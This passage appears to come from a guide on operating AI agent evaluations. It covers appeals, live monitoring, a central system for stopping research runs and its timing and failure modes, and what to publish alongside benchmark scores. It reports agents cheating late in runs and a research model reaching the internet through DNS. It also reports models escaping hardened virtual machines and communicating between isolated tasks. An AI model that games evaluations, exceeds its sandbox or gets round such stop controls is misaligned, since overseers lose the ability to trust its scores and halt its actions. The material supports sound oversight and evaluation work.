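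A developer can appeal on behalf of its agent, which can't appeal for itself as a contestant can. Because the developer has an interest in the result, the appeal should rest on the stored evidence. If an appeal reveals a mistake in a rule, the operator should apply the correction to every model's runs, as a contest does when it rejudges.

### Stopping a run in progress

Agents often cheat late in a run. In the BenchShield study, the median exploit attempt began 60% of the way through, and the median first success came at 76%. Checking only the start of a run would miss most attempts, while live monitoring could catch an attempt before it succeeds.

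An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw what the agents on the package mirror were doing and advised against stopping them. OpenAI set out stricter rules in August. Detectors that examine a model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which review the agent's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

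If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, uncertainty could be a reason to let a run continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

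On 20 September, a research model got online through the DNS lookup service, and the rules did not prevent a long delay in stopping the run. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping research jobs, including training and evaluation runs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

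1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

This takes up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. An agent therefore gains nothing by crashing it, but a fault can interrupt a lot of legitimate research. OpenAI uses the system for all of its most advanced research models and is extending it to other research.

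The 35 seconds begin only once someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, the alert and the human check before that decision may take up to an hour. Cutting off the model doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started. An operator can contain these by freezing the sandbox and revoking its credentials, which preserves the evidence better than deleting everything. If the alert was false, the run can resume, and the pause doesn't count toward its time limit.

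Smaller evaluators can't change the software at a commercial model provider, but they can have their own relay refuse requests from a stopped run.

Operators have to test these controls regularly, because both the agents and the environment change. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the environment where it trains new ones. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes continual testing of this kind in its safeguards. Operators also have to test the means of stopping a run, for example by triggering a harmless alert during a test run and measuring how long the model keeps producing output. Such a test might have revealed the broken shutdown before September.

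### What to publish with a score

Outsiders can't check a result or compare it with another from a percentage alone. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setting.

To make a score checkable, the operator should publish:

- the versions of the benchmark, the harness and the container images
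- the model, its settings and the instructions it received, including the rules
- the limits on time, memory and tokens, and the network access
- the number of attempts at each task, and how many the operator repeated or excluded, with reasons
- the result for each task as well as the average
- how the operator looked for cheating, how many runs it flagged and what happened to them.

A benchmark's version matters even when its name stays the same. After sudo L7 launched, its developers reworded about half of the requests and began grading three attempts once each instead of one attempt three times. Scores in the launch announcement therefore differ from those on the current leaderboard, and Heiner and colleagues report only the current scores.

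Outsiders can calculate how uncertain a score is if they have the results for each task. The sudo L7 leaderboard gives only one figure per model, so readers can work out only a wide range for the margin of error.

Transcripts are the most useful record to publish, but they may contain solutions that later models can find or learn from. CAISI suggests sharing them for a representative subset of tasks, so the rest can stay hidden. It also suggests releasing solution data only on request. If the transcripts must stay private, the operator can still publish the settings and the review method.

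Developers can also have an outside organisation run some of the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, includes a reward-hacking evaluation by the security company Gray Swan. The result of an outside test doesn't depend on the developer's own grading system, but the tester still has to disclose how it obtained the score.
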